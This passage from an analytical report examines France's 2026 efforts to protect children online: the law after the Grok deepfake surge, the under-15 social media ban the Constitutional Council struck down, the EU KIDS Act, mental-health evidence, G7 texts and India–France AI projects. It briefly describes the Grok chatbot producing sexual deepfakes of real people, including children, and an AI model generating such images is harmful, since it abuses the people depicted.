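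American law accepts much of this. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has a similar deadline, but *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) points out that the EU has no fixed deadline, which makes the United States stricter on this point. The free-speech objection is stronger against the Digital Services Act as a whole, which also covers disinformation and other material whose harm people dispute.

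### Which law could have stopped the images

| Law | Did it apply in early January 2026? | What it could do | Why it did not prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| French criminal law | Yes | Punish those responsible | It acts afterwards, and slowly |
| GDPR | Yes | Make X stop altering people's photos | The Irish inquiry began after X's restrictions |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Make X assess and reduce risks in advance | X left Grok out of its risk reports |
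| AI Act's eight original bans | Yes | Nothing in this case | None of them covered sexual deepfakes |
| AI Act's deepfake labels | No, from August 2026 | Make publishers disclose that an image is fake | A label does not undo the abuse |
| AI Act's new ban | No, from December 2026 | Make xAI build in safeguards before launch | It came eleven months too late |

The surge in sexual deepfakes made with Grok was at its worst for about 11 days. No regulator can finish an investigation in that time, though GDPR enforcement can sometimes be quick. In August 2024 the Irish data protection regulator went to court over Grok's training data, and within days X agreed to suspend its use of some Europeans' posts. But X had already restricted Grok's image feature by the time the Irish regulator and the European Commission opened their cases in 2026.

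Only a duty that X had to meet before launch could have prevented most of the harm. The Digital Services Act contained such a duty, requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before introducing it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission could also have challenged X's earlier reports for ignoring Grok. This supports Vergnolle's argument that Europe needed to enforce its existing rules more than it needed a new rule.

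The new ban still fills a gap, because it applies regardless of how a company assesses its own risks and covers small websites that escape the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act. Shultz and colleagues argue that most of the harm happens on such sites. They searched 200 of them and linked 50 members of the European Parliament to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the female members. The count relies partly on pages that only advertised a deepfake tool beside a politician's name or had since disappeared. The researchers found manipulated images still online of eight members, all women.

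French law already forbade these deepfakes when Grok began to produce them, so Macron's principle that the law should protect children online as it does offline would have changed little. His main proposal, an age limit for social media, would not have protected the children in the pictures either, because someone else can make and post such an image of a child who has no account on X.

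## France's plan to ban social media for under-15s

The National Assembly had approved a ban on social networks for under-15s three weeks before Macron announced it in New Delhi. The ban was the most concrete support he could offer for his promise to children. Parliament passed the law in July 2026, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in August, 18 days before the ban was due to start. The government then wrote a milder bill, which the European Commission was still examining in early December.

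### The first bill

Laure Miller, a deputy from Macron's camp, filed the bill in November 2025. She had been rapporteur for a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok that recommended a ban. The Assembly approved the bill on 26 January 2026 by 130 votes to 21, under a fast-track procedure.

Morin-Desailly (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission de la culture*, examined the bill for the Senate, which voted for a two-tier version at the end of March. That version would have banned under-15s only from networks that the government listed as harmful after consulting the media regulator, Arcom, and allowed them to use others with a parent's permission. On 20 July, deputies and senators agreed to drop the two tiers and ban all social networks for under-15s, according to LCP's *Les parlementaires d'accord pour interdire l'ensemble des réseaux sociaux*. Parliament adopted the joint text the next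 day.

The text that the Assemblée nationale published forbids under-15s to use any "online social network service" provided by an online platform, with exemptions for online encyclopaedias, educational and scientific directories, and sites for sharing open-source software. The definition covers any platform where users can connect, talk to each other, share content and discover other users. TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat clearly fit, and a video game with a busy chat function might too.

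The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September 2026 and to existing ones from 1 January 2027 (罗, 2026, *法国宪法委员会否决15岁以下社媒禁令*). The extra four months for existing accounts made practical sense, because platforms would have had to check the ages of all their current users, including adults.

### Ways to check a user's age

The law did not specify how platforms should check ages. There are four main methods, and none is both precise and hard to cheat.

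| Method | What the user does | What the platform learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Photographs an ID card, often with a selfie | Name and date of birth, unless another firm does the check | A leak exposes identities, and some people have no papers |
| Facial age estimation | Takes a short video selfie | An estimated age | Errors of a year or more are common, so it is poor at telling 14 from 15 |
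| Inference from behaviour | Nothing | A guess based on contacts, posts and the age of the account | The platform has to watch the child first |
| Proof-of-age app | Proves their age once to a trusted issuer | Only that the user is old enough | A child can borrow an older person's phone |

The app is the best of these for privacy. In July 2025 the Commission published a design for such an app, and France, Greece and Spain were among the first countries to test it. The issuer sees the identity document but not which sites the person visits, and the site receives only a yes or no. This protects privacy only if the issuer and the site can't compare their records, so users have to trust the design or its auditors.

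### The Digital Services Act

EU law limits France's power to impose new duties on platforms. The Digital Services Act is meant to replace 27 national rulebooks with one. It puts the Commission in charge of the largest platforms and leaves most supervision of the others to the country where they are based, which for many American companies is Ireland. In 2023 France passed a law requiring platforms to get a parent's consent before opening an account for a child under 15, but it never took effect because the Commission considered it incompatible with EU rules.

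Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, a country may set a minimum age for social media, and platforms should enforce it with reliable age checks. This explains why the French ban forbids the child's access but doesn't specify what the company must do. If a large platform then let in 14-year-olds, it could be breaching its duty under the Digital Services Act to protect minors. The Commission, not France, would decide whether to punish the platform, and could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

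Even so, the Commission objected in early July 2026 that the bill would encroach on the Digital Services Act, according to Satellifacts' *Réseaux sociaux* (2026). Clubic's *Bruxelles retoque la loi sur les réseaux sociaux* (2026) reported that Arcom's role was one of the problems, and that Parliament had until 10 August to revise the text. Two weeks later the deputies and senators removed the graded system that gave Arcom this role, which seems to have made the bill easier to defend in Brussels but harder in Paris.

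### The Constitutional Council's objections

Deputies from the left-wing party La France Insoumise and from the Socialist group took the law to the Constitutional Council. In their appeal, PS (2026), the Socialists fully shared the law's aims and listed endless scrolling, the lack of limits on screen time and poor moderation as dangers. One signatory, Arthur Delaporte, had reported the Grok images to prosecutors in January. He had also chaired the TikTok inquiry, and he and Miller, who wrote its report, now disagreed over its main recommendation.

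In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the judges accepted that protecting children from addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud can justify limits on their access. They rejected this ban for three reasons:

1. It covered too many services. The law set no condition about a service's features, content or dangers, so it could apply to services with no established risk to children. The judges mentioned messaging apps, hobby and mutual-aid sites, and games with social features.
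2. It gave parents no say. A parent who knew the risks could not lift the ban or allow a particular service, and the law took no account of a child's age, maturity or family situation.
3. It forced everyone, adults included, to prove their age, without setting conditions or limits on how platforms could ask for that proof.

The first two made the ban a disproportionate restriction on freedom of expression, which in French constitutional law includes the freedom to use online services. The third concerned privacy. Macron could hardly blame political opponents for the decision, because the Council's president, Richard Ferrand, is a long-standing ally he had appointed the year before.

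The decision probably matters most because it shows what lawmakers would need to fix in the ban. Techdirt's *French Constitutional Council Blocks Under-15 Social Media Ban* (2026) presented it as a ruling that should concern every other EU country. The decision binds only France, but courts elsewhere in Europe also ask whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, so a blanket ban with no role for parents would face similar questions there.

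### The second bill

Macron immediately asked for a "legally strong" replacement and wanted Parliament to adopt it by spring 2027, according to Telecompaper's *French court blocks social media ban for under-15s*. Former Prime Minister Gabriel Attal called for a referendum instead. Macron's term ends in May 2027 and he cannot run again, so he has little time for a third attempt.

The government sent the new bill to Brussels on 14 September. The European Commission's *Détails de la notification* describes a ban limited to networks with listed features that put under-15s at risk. The list borrows from the Commission's guidelines. The bill also has many more exemptions and lets parents lift the ban for children aged 13 and 14. These changes address the Council's first two objections fairly directly. Whether the bill addresses the third depends on its safeguards for age checks, which the judges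 would probably examine closely if deputies challenged the law again.

France cannot adopt the bill before 15 December, when the Commission's standard examination period ends, and a formal objection would add a month. Support in Paris is also weaker than in January. *Protection des mineurs en ligne* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) reported on 3 December that the Senate's European affairs committee had backed a resolution by Morin-Desailly and the Communist senator Pierre Ouzoulias. The two senators want companies to build safer services from the start, under graduated European rules, rather than rely on a single age limit. The resolution doesn't bind the government, but the bill has to pass the Senate.

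### The EU KIDS Act

On 7 September Macron asked Commission President von der Leyen to press ahead with a European law. Barbarit (2026), in *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans*, pointed out that agreement among 27 countries could take long enough to disrupt Macron's timetable. The Commission's expert panel favoured an age limit of 13 and France favoured 15, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*. The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ten days after Macron's request, using both ages.

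| Age | French law of July 2026 | French bill of September 2026 | Proposed EU KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | Banned from nearly all social networks | Banned from networks with listed risky features | No accounts; child-friendly video through a tool that parents control |
| 13 and 14 | The same ban | The same ban, unless a parent lifts it | A "mini account" run through a parent's account |
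| 15 and over | Allowed | Allowed | Own account allowed |

Under the KIDS Act, platforms would have to limit the social contacts of mini accounts and cap their use at an hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). So for a 14-year-old whose parents agree, the French bill is now more permissive than the KIDS Act. The act would also require safer design (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*), and companies could face fines of up to 6% of turnover.

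The Parliament and the member governments still have to approve it. The Commission hopes for a deal within months, but the German news agency DPA, carried by InternetUA's *ЗМІ* (2026), warned that it could take years. To keep governments focused on the European law, the Commission announced on 29 October that it would pause overlapping national bills for 12 months. It feared that age limits would differ between countries and that governments with their own bans would be in no hurry to agree on a European one, according to The New Indian Express' *EU hits pause on country-level social media bans for children* (2026).

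Austria, which wanted an age limit of 14, was the first country to have its law delayed. News.at's *Social-Media-Verbot vorerst auf Eis gelegt* (2026) reported that the Austrian law cannot take effect before late July 2027 without risking legal action by the Commission. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible, called it unacceptable for Brussels to block national laws before it had finished a European one.

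France will probably avoid this delay because it submitted its bill three days before the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Commission spokesman Regnier would not confirm that. Even if France gets its ban, the ban may not last long in its current form, because an EU regulation overrides conflicting national law.

### AI chatbots

Macron's promise to children also covered AI, but the French ban would do little to limit their use of it. The July law covered services where users communicate with one another, which excluded stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots inside social networks, such as Grok on X or My AI on Snapchat, would be off limits only because the whole network was. Services that let users publish chatbot characters and browse other people's were a borderline case.

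The French ban would not have covered Adam Raine, whose family sued OpenAI, both because he was 16 and because he used a stand-alone chatbot.

The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act goes further than Macron's own bill and matters more for the AI half of his promise. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* lists "AI systems" alongside risky digital services, and *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the law would switch off AI chatbots for minors.

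### Evidence on social media and mental health

Von der Leyen presented the KIDS Act as a public health measure, according to *EU Proposes 'Kids Act' Banning Social Media Under 13* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Most researchers agree that heavy social media use and poor mental health go together, but they disagree about how large the link is and how much of it is causal.

*Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Kelly et al., 2018) studied almost 11,000 British 14-year-olds. Girls who used social media for five hours a day or more scored 50% higher on a scale of depressive symptoms than girls who used it for one to three hours. Among boys the difference was 35%. The study compared different children at one point in time, so it cannot show whether social media made them unhappy or unhappy children spent more time online. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology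 Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. But its measure of technology use included television and games, and an average can hide serious harm to a few teenagers.

Studies that can isolate cause and effect mostly involve adults. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. An effect of that size is about the difference between the middle of the population and the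 46th percentile, which is small for one person but could matter across millions.

Younger teenagers may be more sensitive to social media. *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media* (Orben et al., 2022) found, in British data on 17,000 people aged 10 to 21, that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. This partly supports an age limit in the early teens, but not 15 specifically, and a ban for under-15s would end midway through the sensitive period for boys.

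The best argument for a ban, rather than advice to parents, is that a child who quits Instagram alone loses touch with friends who stay. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) found that American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept it, but would pay $28 for everyone at their college to leave. If children feel the same way, experiments in which individuals quit will underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving together. None of these studies tested a national ban for under-15s.

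### Australia's ban

Australia is testing such a ban. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not punish children or parents. Unlike the French law, it gave no extra time for existing accounts.

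In January the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts. This shows that companies can act quickly when they face large fines, but the number of accounts is a poor measure of how many children stopped using social media. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts or old ones they no longer used. A child can also open a new account with a false age.

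Teenagers began evading the ban at once. Some told reporters that they had fooled facial age checks or used an older relative's face. Smaller apps that the ban did not name rose up the download charts, though the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, said that this had not led to a lasting rise in use. But by the end of March, the regulator had found that many under-16s still had accounts, and it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over possible breaches.

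Australia's experience suggests only that a ban removes many accounts and makes social media less convenient for children to use. Evidence on mental health will take longer. Researchers also have no unaffected group of Australian children for comparison, because the ban began nationwide on the same day.

### Privacy, children's rights and displacement

Opponents of age limits worry most about privacy, because a platform can't identify children without also checking adults' ages. A leaked database of identity documents could harm far more people than the ban protects. A proof-of-age app reduces this risk considerably, but only if the law requires platforms to use it or something equally private. If companies are free to choose, some will pick the cheapest method or one that gives them more data.

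Another objection is that the ban infringes children's own rights. La France Insoumise argued in its appeal (LFI, 2026) that freedom of expression protects access to the means of communication as well as the right to speak. A gay teenager in a hostile village, or a child with a rare illness, may only find people who understand them online. Letting parents lift the ban helps the child with the illness more than the gay teenager, who may be hiding their sexuality from their parents. Supporters of the ban reply that societies restrict children's freedom in many ways for their own good, and that a 14-year-old can still read, search and send messages. That reply was weak for the July law, which had no exemption for messaging apps, but it is stronger for a bill that targets particular features.

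The Australian downloads suggest that displacement is a real but limited problem. Children who leave large platforms may move to smaller ones with worse moderation. A ban based on features handles this better than a list of named platforms, because it would cover a new app with endless scrolling from its first day. The regulator would still have to notice the app, and young teenagers would probably find it sooner.

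### Modi and "this club"

In New Delhi, Macron told Modi, "you will join this club." India's national government has not done so. Its electronics minister, Vaishnaw, said during the summit week that officials were discussing age-based restrictions with social media companies. But on 30 September, The New Indian Express ran the headline "Government denies plans to curb social media access for under-18s". The denial leaves room for a lower age limit, but it suggests that India is unlikely to join soon.

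From May 2027, India's data protection rules will require companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they handle the personal data of anyone under 18, and the underlying law forbids advertising targeted at children. On paper, this covers more children than the French ban, but a child of any age can still join social media if their parents agree.

Some Indian states have been keener. In March the chief minister of Karnataka, whose capital Bengaluru is the centre of India's technology industry, announced a ban for under-16s, and Andhra Pradesh's chief minister announced one for under-13s. Like France, which is constrained by EU law, both states may struggle to enforce a ban, because India's constitution gives power over communications to the national government.

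Macron has had more success with his European neighbours. According to InternetUA, Greece has passed rules that will ban under-15s from social media from 1 January 2027, making it the first EU country to set a date. Greece drafted the rules well before the Commission's proposal, so it avoided the 12-month delay. Its ban will therefore probably take effect before the one Macron promised in France.

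News.at lists Spain, by contrast, among the countries affected by the Commission's delay, along with Poland, Denmark and Slovenia. Two weeks before the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Sánchez had announced that Spain would ban social media for under-16s and make executives personally responsible for illegal content.

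## Child protection under France's G7 presidency

The G7 works by consensus and nothing it adopts binds its members, so Macron could not use it to pass a law, but he could hope to get the United States, whose companies run most of the services he was worried about, to agree on a common position. The G7 agreed on two texts, one from digital ministers in May 2026 and one from the leaders in June. Neither contains an age limit for social media, a new legal duty or a penalty. Information about what followed is limited, and by early December there was little sign that either text had changed what governments or companies do.

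### France's programme

On 3 February, 16 days before Macron's promise in New Delhi, French ministers had already listed child protection among four priorities for the G7's digital work, as Newman and Coin-Deleau (2026) reported in *France says digital G7 priorities include security, AI uptake, children's safety*. The others were AI security, the use of AI by small companies, and sustainable technology.

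According to the French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the press pack for the ministers' meeting, France wanted G7 members to recognise the risks to minors, agree on principles for a safe digital space, and press governments and companies to act, including on the risks of generative AI. France's only precise demand was for age checks that exclude self-declaration, so that users could no longer get in by ticking a box or typing a false date of birth. The press pack reports that 67% of children aged 8 to 10 in France say they have a social media account, although most networks set a minimum age of 13.

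Officials negotiated from late February until two days before the ministers met. Education ministers also discussed minors online on 19 May, but their meeting produced only the G7's *Communiqué of the French Presidency* (2026), a summary by the chair rather than a joint declaration.

### What the ministers and leaders agreed

The G7 digital ministers adopted seven principles at their meeting in Paris on 29 May. The principles cover age checks, safe design, sexual abuse material, parental controls, education, risk assessment, and cooperation with researchers and others. The G7 leaders issued the *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) at their summit in Evian on 17 June. Both texts use the term "age assurance", which includes estimating a user's age as well as verifying it.

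| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | "Effective age assurance is key", by the "least invasive means" | Companies should develop "effective and innovative age assurance mechanisms" |
| Chatbots | They "can replicate or exacerbate existing risks" | "It is important" for companies to add safe default settings, parental controls and age checks |
| Sexual deepfakes | Prevention, within members' "current applicable legal obligations" | Companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures" |
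| Recommended posts and videos | Systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement" | Systems should favour suitable content and reduce risks |
| Deadline | None | Ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026 |

All seven members and the EU took part in the ministers' meeting, with Kratsios representing the United States. The ministers noted that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to the principles. The leaders added similar qualifications about "national circumstances".

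Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the leaders' call. In New Delhi, Macron had asked countries like India to back his measures, Bloomberg reported, so India's support was a modest success for him. But he had also told Modi that India would join the "club" of countries with social media bans, and the call sets no minimum age and commits India to much less.

The G7 leaders used their firmest language about sexual deepfakes, calling the prohibition of child sexual abuse material, grooming and sexual extortion "a non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI systems. This covers the companies that make image generators as well as the platforms that carry the images, which is the right approach after Grok, where one group of companies did both. The wording on adults is weaker. The leaders promised to prohibit "criminal activity related to" intimate images made or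 shared without consent, but they did not ask governments to change any law that allows people to make such images of adults.

The leaders went further on chatbots than their ministers had three weeks earlier. They asked for specific safeguards, though in mild terms ("it is important"). The ministers mentioned chatbots only when describing the risks, and none of their seven principles is about them, although the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* says the principles are "centred around" several aims, including dealing with the risks of AI chatbots.

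The G7 had already adopted a voluntary action plan against child sexual exploitation in 2021, which the ministers referred to in their new principles, so the British claim of a "first-ever" approach also needs qualifying. The 2026 text was new in covering a much wider range of harms, such as compulsive use and unsuitable content.

### What France did not get

The agreed text left out France's demand to exclude self-declaration. The ministers asked for "robust" and "reliable" age checks, which a tick box does not provide, but they also asked for the least invasive means, and no check is less invasive than a tick box. The text therefore gives some support both to companies that want to keep their tick boxes and to regulators that want to abolish them.

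In the principles France negotiated with other governments, the ministers also wrote that age checks should allow for parental consent "when needed". Less than two months later, France's Parliament passed a ban that gave parents no say, and the Constitutional Council struck it down partly for that reason.

France had more success with the ministers than with the leaders on addictive design. In its press pack, France blamed business models that depend on capturing users' attention, and the ministers agreed that recommendation systems should not maximise minors' time and attention. This is one of the few principles that could cost a platform money, since platforms earn advertising revenue from that attention. The leaders welcomed the principles as a whole, but wrote only that addictive design features "have raised concerns".

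Macron had also demanded in New Delhi that companies disclose how their algorithms work. The leaders agreed that policymaking "benefits from" shared data and impartial evaluation of AI models and algorithms, but did not require any company to provide either.

In *Can the G7 join together to protect young people online?*, a commentary published by the University of Sheffield, politics student Harrison-Taylor (2026) argues that child safety "failed to emerge as a major outcome" because the leaders concentrated on Iran and Ukraine. The summit's timetable partly supports this, since the leaders left AI and social media until the last day of a meeting dominated by Trump and the two wars, according to Al-Monitor's *Macron winds up G7 with AI, Trump dinner* (2026). But they did adopt a separate text on minors, when they could easily have given the subject only a paragraph in a longer statement.

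Macron had promised only to make child protection a priority, and France did so by putting it before education ministers, digital ministers and leaders within a month. France failed to obtain any measure that companies could be punished for ignoring.

### American reservations and common ground

France needed American consent, which limited what it could achieve, but the two governments disagreed more about the energy and resources that AI consumes than about child protection. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reported that American reservations had weakened the ministers' text on data centres. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, admitted that France could hardly count on "very precise, robust actions" from Washington on that subject, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026).

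The United States had little reason to refuse the G7 texts on minors. It already accepted child protection as a legitimate aim, and the texts avoid its main objections to European rules, which concern adults' speech and the obligations that foreign authorities impose on American companies. The ministers called freedom of expression and privacy "fundamental to free societies". Neither text mentions hate speech, which Macron had complained about in New Delhi, and both contain requests to companies rather than requirements. The G7 does not publish its drafts, so outsiders can't tell which government asked for which words.

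The United States was one obstacle to a common age limit, and the differences between G7 members' laws were another. *G7 France*, a publication prepared for the Evian summit, describes these differences. Britain was already enforcing its Online Safety Act, which has obliged platforms to protect children since July 2025. Germany had a committee studying a social media ban for under-16s, Canada had not passed its planned law on online harms, Japan preferred voluntary measures, and the US Congress was still debating the Kids Online Safety Act. *G7 France* argues that these differences made a common G7 position more valuable. They also made agreement harder, because each government could accept only terms that fitted its existing or planned laws.

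The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto criticised the reliance on voluntary action by companies. It pointed out that the ministers' principle on sexual abuse material refers the AI industry to a set of voluntary principles. Those principles date from 2020, before ordinary people could make a convincing sexual deepfake with a chatbot, and the G7 had already encouraged companies to endorse them in 2021. The scale of the Grok scandal suggests that voluntary promises are not enough.

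### National laws

A G7 text can take effect if members write it into national law. By December 2026 there was no clear case of this, and on the toughest measures the G7 had mostly followed its members. The EU's negotiators agreed on 7 May, three weeks before the digital ministers met, to ban sexual deepfake systems. Trump had signed the American law on removing non-consensual intimate images in 2025. Britain's consultation on restrictions for under-16s, including possible bans and curfews, closed a few days before the Paris meeting, and France had been working on its own ban since 2025.

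The texts may still help a government that wants to do more. If opponents call age checks an eccentric French idea, a minister can now reply that the United States and Japan have endorsed the principle. This political advantage is small, and it would be hard to prove that it had decided any vote.

Privacy regulators could act sooner, because they can apply laws that already exist. *G7 privacy chiefs push safer digital spaces for children* (Khan, 2026) reports that the G7's data protection authorities devoted their annual meeting in June to children's privacy online. Their powers come from national law, so a common G7 position can influence what they investigate but can't let them impose new penalties.

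### Pledges from companies

La Nación's *El G7 llamó a los líderes de empresas de IA a proteger* (2026) reported that the leaders at Evian also directly asked the heads of AI companies to guarantee safe, protected and age-appropriate experiences. OpenAI already had parental controls, which covered part of the request.

A more definite commitment seemed close in November. *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) reported on 10 November that OpenAI and Anthropic were due to commit to a charter that day at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. Journal du Net also reported, in *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), that the forum was expected to adopt a charter. Both reports appeared before the planned signing, so neither confirms that the companies committed.

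Even if both companies signed the charter, it would not cover the services behind most of Macron's complaints, because neither company made Grok or runs a large social network. Its effect would also depend on how well compliance could be checked, and a company can usually leave a voluntary charter without penalty.

Macron now wanted more than the G7 had agreed. In June the leaders had asked companies for safer settings, but had not suggested banning any chatbot. Macron told the newspaper Les Échos that certain uses of AI should be banned if they put children at risk. A committee of experts was due to give him its recommendations on 10 November.

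### The end-of-year deadline

The leaders' only deadline was for their digital ministers, who were to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026. The ministers met online on 20 October, with young people's safety as one of two subjects. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the meeting, based on material from Japan's communications ministry. The five partner countries that had supported the Evian call joined only for the discussion of young people's safety. But the chair's statement afterwards dealt only with the security of the most advanced AI models, and the account mentions no assessment of whether companies had applied the principles on minors.

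In the G7 *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), adopted in May, France undertook to "initiate discussions" on a scientific initiative. By October, it had proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and the governments planned further discussions on how to launch it. Progress has been slow, but the platform could be useful because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and know even less about chatbots.

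The G7 already has a better model for following up voluntary promises. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, begun in 2023, developers of advanced AI publish reports on how they follow an international code of conduct. 春夏冬 counts 19 organisations in the first round in April 2025 and 31 in October 2026. Reporting is voluntary and the developers describe their own conduct, but outsiders can compare the answers and see who has not replied. The principles on minors have no equivalent, so ministers who want to assess progress must rely on what companies and governments choose to tell them.

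France has also tried to continue the work with a larger group of countries. The French foreign ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* presents a new coalition on children and AI as building on the G7 presidency. The coalition includes Austria, Brazil and Canada, and plans to take up UN Secretary-General Guterres's call for an "AI Child Safety Pledge". It can adopt stronger language than the G7 because membership is voluntary and reluctant governments can stay out, but those governments may include the one that matters most to the companies.

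The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will decide whether digital ministers discuss child protection again. It could put the subject on the agenda without changing its position, since the texts it accepted in 2026 create no new legal duties for American companies, and American law already requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images on request.

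## The India–France AI partnership

Macron needed American consent for anything the G7 adopted, but not for his projects with India. In New Delhi he listed several of these projects as examples of a "sovereign AI" that the two countries could build together. The clearest results by December 2026 were a research centre in New Delhi and a prototype device that translates Indian languages.

The two governments' joint statement on Macron's visit (PMINDIA, 2026) includes the health centre and the Year of Innovation, as well as a new centre for digital science that Macron left out of his speech. It does not mention the hospital project in Bengaluru, the translation device or the sustainability challenge with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

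| Project | Who runs it | Money announced | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI health centre, New Delhi | AIIMS, Sorbonne University and the Paris Brain Institute | None | Opened on 18 February; summer school planned for 2027 |
| Hospital administration, Bengaluru | St John's Research Institute and H Company, a French start-up | None | Agreed in February, starting with a study of how the hospital works |
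| Offline translation device | Bhashini, India's public language AI programme, and Current AI | Prizes of up to 8 million rupees (about $83,000) | Working prototype; contest for developers since June |
| Challenge for sustainable AI models | France, India and UNESCO | None | Launched on 19 February |
| Digital science centre | Inria, France's computing research institute, and India's science department | None | Declaration of intent signed |
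| Year of Innovation | Both governments | None | Opened in Mumbai on 17 February; events in both countries |

The announcements also give no staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how large each project is. Macron said least about the UNESCO challenge. He did not specify a prize, a timetable or how the most sustainable model would be chosen.

### Brain scans and hospital paperwork

The health centre had been in preparation the longest. According to Sorbonne University's *RUSH symposium, India 2026* (2026), the partners discussed it at a conference in September 2024, signed a letter of intent a year later and had a memorandum by January 2026. Macron's visit was the occasion for an opening ceremony, but the partners would probably have gone ahead without the summit.

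The centre will begin with brain diseases. The Paris Brain Institute's *Inauguration of the Franco-Indian Center for AI* (2026) describes plans to combine different kinds of patient data to improve diagnosis, make brain scans cheaper, train researchers and advise on health policy. The partners are also developing a joint master's degree.

The cheaper scans would come from low-field MRI machines, which have weaker magnets than ordinary scanners. These machines cost much less but produce blurrier pictures, which AI can sharpen. But the AI could add false detail or smooth away a small tumour. Researchers will have to compare its pictures with ordinary scans of the same patients before doctors can rely on them.

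Doing this work in two countries makes scientific sense, because a model trained only on French patients may do badly on Indian ones. But the partners haven't explained in their announcements who will control the patients' data. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy on AI, suggested one answer at another summit session, recorded in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). She said a trusted third party could hold health data, share it with researchers looking for cures and refuse it to insurers who want to set prices.

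The Bengaluru project is a deal between St John’s Research Institute and H Company, with encouragement from Indian ministers. H Company makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to the institute's *St John’s ties up with French firm to advance agentic AI* (2026), the company will first study how the hospital manages its resources and coordinates clinical staff, then adapt its agents to the hospital's software and let them allocate resources in a working hospital. The chief of nursing helped to design the project, which is a good sign, since nurses do much of the paperwork. Administration is also a safer place to start than diagnosis, though a bad staffing decision can still harm patients.

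### A translator that works without the internet

Current AI, Bhashini's partner on the translation device, is a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that aims to build AI in the public interest. It started at the Paris summit with about $400 million. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, said engineers from the two organisations had built the device in five or six weeks.

They designed their first application for people with impaired vision. The user presses a button and asks about something nearby, and the device takes a picture and answers without an internet connection:

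1. A speech recognition model turns the spoken question into text in the user's language.
2. A translation model turns the text into English.
3. A language model writes an answer in English, using the question and the picture.
4. The translation model turns the answer back into the user's language.
5. A speech model reads it aloud.

On stage, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. A Bhashini manager said his team had compressed the models to fit the device without losing accuracy. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely and usually makes the model a little worse, so his claim needs a more thorough test than the few questions asked on stage.

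Mistakes can also build up from one step to the next. If each of the five steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, only about 77% of the answers would be correct. Going through English adds another risk, because a local word for a crop or an illness may have no good English equivalent.

Bdeir argued for open hardware on the grounds that dependence often starts with a device. A big company sells the device, start-ups build products for it, and soon they all rely on something they do not control. She compared her alternative to Linux, the free operating system that anyone can change. The prototype runs on a processor from Nvidia, an American company. Current AI's lead engineer said the software would also work on other processors, which would make it easier to switch, but the first version still depends on the industry Macron wanted an alternative to.

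The follow-up was slower and smaller than the launch suggested. Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the summit, said a contest for developers would open on 25 February, and Bdeir mentioned a prize of about $110,000. The contest that Bhashini and Current AI launched in June offered about $83,000 and had a deadline of 5 July, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Vyoma Frugal AI Innovation Challenge* (2026).

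Asianet Newsable reported that 20 teams would get developer kits and that government departments might adopt the winners' applications. Adoption could matter more than the prize, because a small team lacks a department's ability to distribute thousands of devices. In *India’s AI hackathon seeks to build local, open-source tech*, Bhattacharya (2026) described India's effort as part of a broader vision of AI as public infrastructure beyond Silicon Valley.

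### "Sovereign" and "inclusive"

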